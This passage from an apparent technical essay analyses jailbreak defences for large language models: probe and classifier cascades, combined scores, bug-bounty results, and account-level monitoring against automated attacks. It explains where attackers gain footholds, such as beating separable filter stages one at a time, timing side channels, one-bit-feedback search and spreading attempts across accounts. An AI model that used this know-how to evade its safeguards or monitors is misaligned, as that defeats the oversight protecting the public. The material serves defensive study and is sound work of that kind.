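The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade in which the first classifier is about a third the size of the second. The first classifier can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users, because it only passes them to the second classifier for review.

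They then replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that reads the guarded model's own internal activity. Let $\psi_t$ be the list of internal values after token $t$. The probe multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds the results:

$$
z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b.
$$

A high $z_t$ suggests that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds little computation because it uses values the model already computes. In the researchers' example, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

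Each training example had one label for the whole exchange, even though a harmful answer may begin harmlessly, so ordinary training would teach the probe to flag harmless openings. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block. Both changes reduced the attack success rate.

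In the final system, the probe watches every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two scores then combine into one:

$$
z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.
$$

The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Pipelines built from similar language models tend to lack this kind of diversity.

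| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. This is a very large saving, though part of it came from newer classifier models and better engineering. The refusal rate fell by about a third from the 0.073% of the researchers' own rebuilt version of the two-filter design. The 87% drop that Anthropic advertises is measured against the 0.38% in the original paper.

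The evidence that the final system is robust is also weaker than it looks in the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. If the final system had been as weak as the two-filter design, that many attempts would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is stronger evidence that joint judgement helps. No attack in the final test got the system to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

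### Whether joining the stages hides them

An exchange classifier removes the boundary between the input and output filters, so an attacker can no longer beat them one at a time. Combining the probe and classifier scores also hides the attacker's progress. Suppose the pipeline blocks anything with a combined score above 0, and a request scores 2 on the probe and 1 on the classifier, for a combined score of 1.55. A rewording brings the classifier's score down to −2, which would be a clear pass if the classifier were a separate stage. The combined score only falls to 0.2, so the pipeline blocks the request again and the attacker sees no change.

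Adding the two scores can also let through exchanges that two separate filters would block, because a low enough score from one can outweigh a high score from the other. The cascade has a similar gap, since the classifier never runs on an exchange that the probe scores as safe. The probe and classifier therefore form one better stage rather than giving the attacker an extra stage to beat.

Customers can still distinguish the model's own refusals from classifier blocks. Anthropic's systems have become less separable as a by-product of better detection, and neither *Constitutional Classifiers* nor its successor measured how much protection hiding the remaining differences would add. The cascade also creates a boundary between the probe and the second check. If the second check noticeably delays an answer it accepts, the delay reveals that the probe flagged the exchange. A developer should measure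 that delay before treating the system as inseparable.

Another advantage of the probe is that nobody can test it without the guarded model's internal activity, so a leaked copy of the probe alone would be nearly useless to an attacker. Anthropic also says probes are harder to fool than filters that read text. That may be too optimistic, because McKenzie and colleagues cite research by Bailey and others in which attackers got around monitors that, like probes, read a model's internal activity.

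### Monitoring across queries and accounts

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, found that one bit of feedback from a classifier can be enough for an automated attack to succeed. A product can hardly avoid revealing whether it answered, so hiding the stages cannot be the last line of defence. The paper also found that the attack's search raises many flags, which gives the defender an advantage.

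UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* recommends monitoring traffic in batches instead of judging each interaction alone. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans and expect that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. Anthropic and OpenAI developed specific countermeasures before publication.

OpenAI says that if an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk levels with GPT-5, it returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole company. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a user blocked by mistake stays blocked. It also asks companies to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

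A simple count of flags is fair to most honest users but very unfair to some. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 ordinary requests gets half a flag on average and would almost never reach a limit of 20. But false positives are concentrated among certain users. If the filters flag 30% of a biologist's requests (another invented figure), the biologist reaches 20 flags after about 67 requests. A developer with strict limits therefore needs a way to verify legitimate specialists, such as OpenAI's special access programme for the life sciences.

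Attackers can respond by spreading their attempts over many accounts, like the 15 in the earlier example. If the monitor grouped similar requests from all accounts and acted when a group reached 20 flags, it would interrupt the search after 20 tries, however many accounts the attacker had. This works only if the monitor recognises the variations as related. It can also act against innocent users, since a whole class may submit the same chemistry assignment and a popular prompt may spread overnight.

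Privacy limits what a monitor can do. Some business customers pay for OpenAI not to retain their data. For them, OpenAI adds safeguards on individual requests, but UK AISI considers this kind of defence insufficient on its own. A provider could keep only a count of flags, which would reveal little about a customer, but the provider could not then compare requests between accounts.

Monitoring is also slow, and no one can recall an answer that has already reached a user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" meant to limit what an attacker gains from an early success. The classifiers deliberately block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless material, and the developer has time to notice. The margin also causes more refusals for honest users.

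In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a bypass of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic considered the behaviour the bypass unlocked routine defensive work, but still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Defenders have to rely on private filters and better detection against attacks prepared on a proxy, because monitoring mostly misses them. In the table, separable access means the attacker can test the filters elsewhere but must use the product to reach the model.

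| Measure | Separable | Semi-separable | Inseparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform refusals | Little help | Strong help, if timing is hidden too | Needed to keep it inseparable |
| Running every stage | Little help | Partial help, and only with uniform refusals | Not enough without a common delay |
| Private filters | Strong help | Help against practice on similar filters | Help against transfer |
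| Joint judgement | Help, especially from probes | Fewer stages to attack separately | Help through better detection |
| Monitoring | Misses tests run elsewhere | Strong help | Strong help, but weak against transfer |
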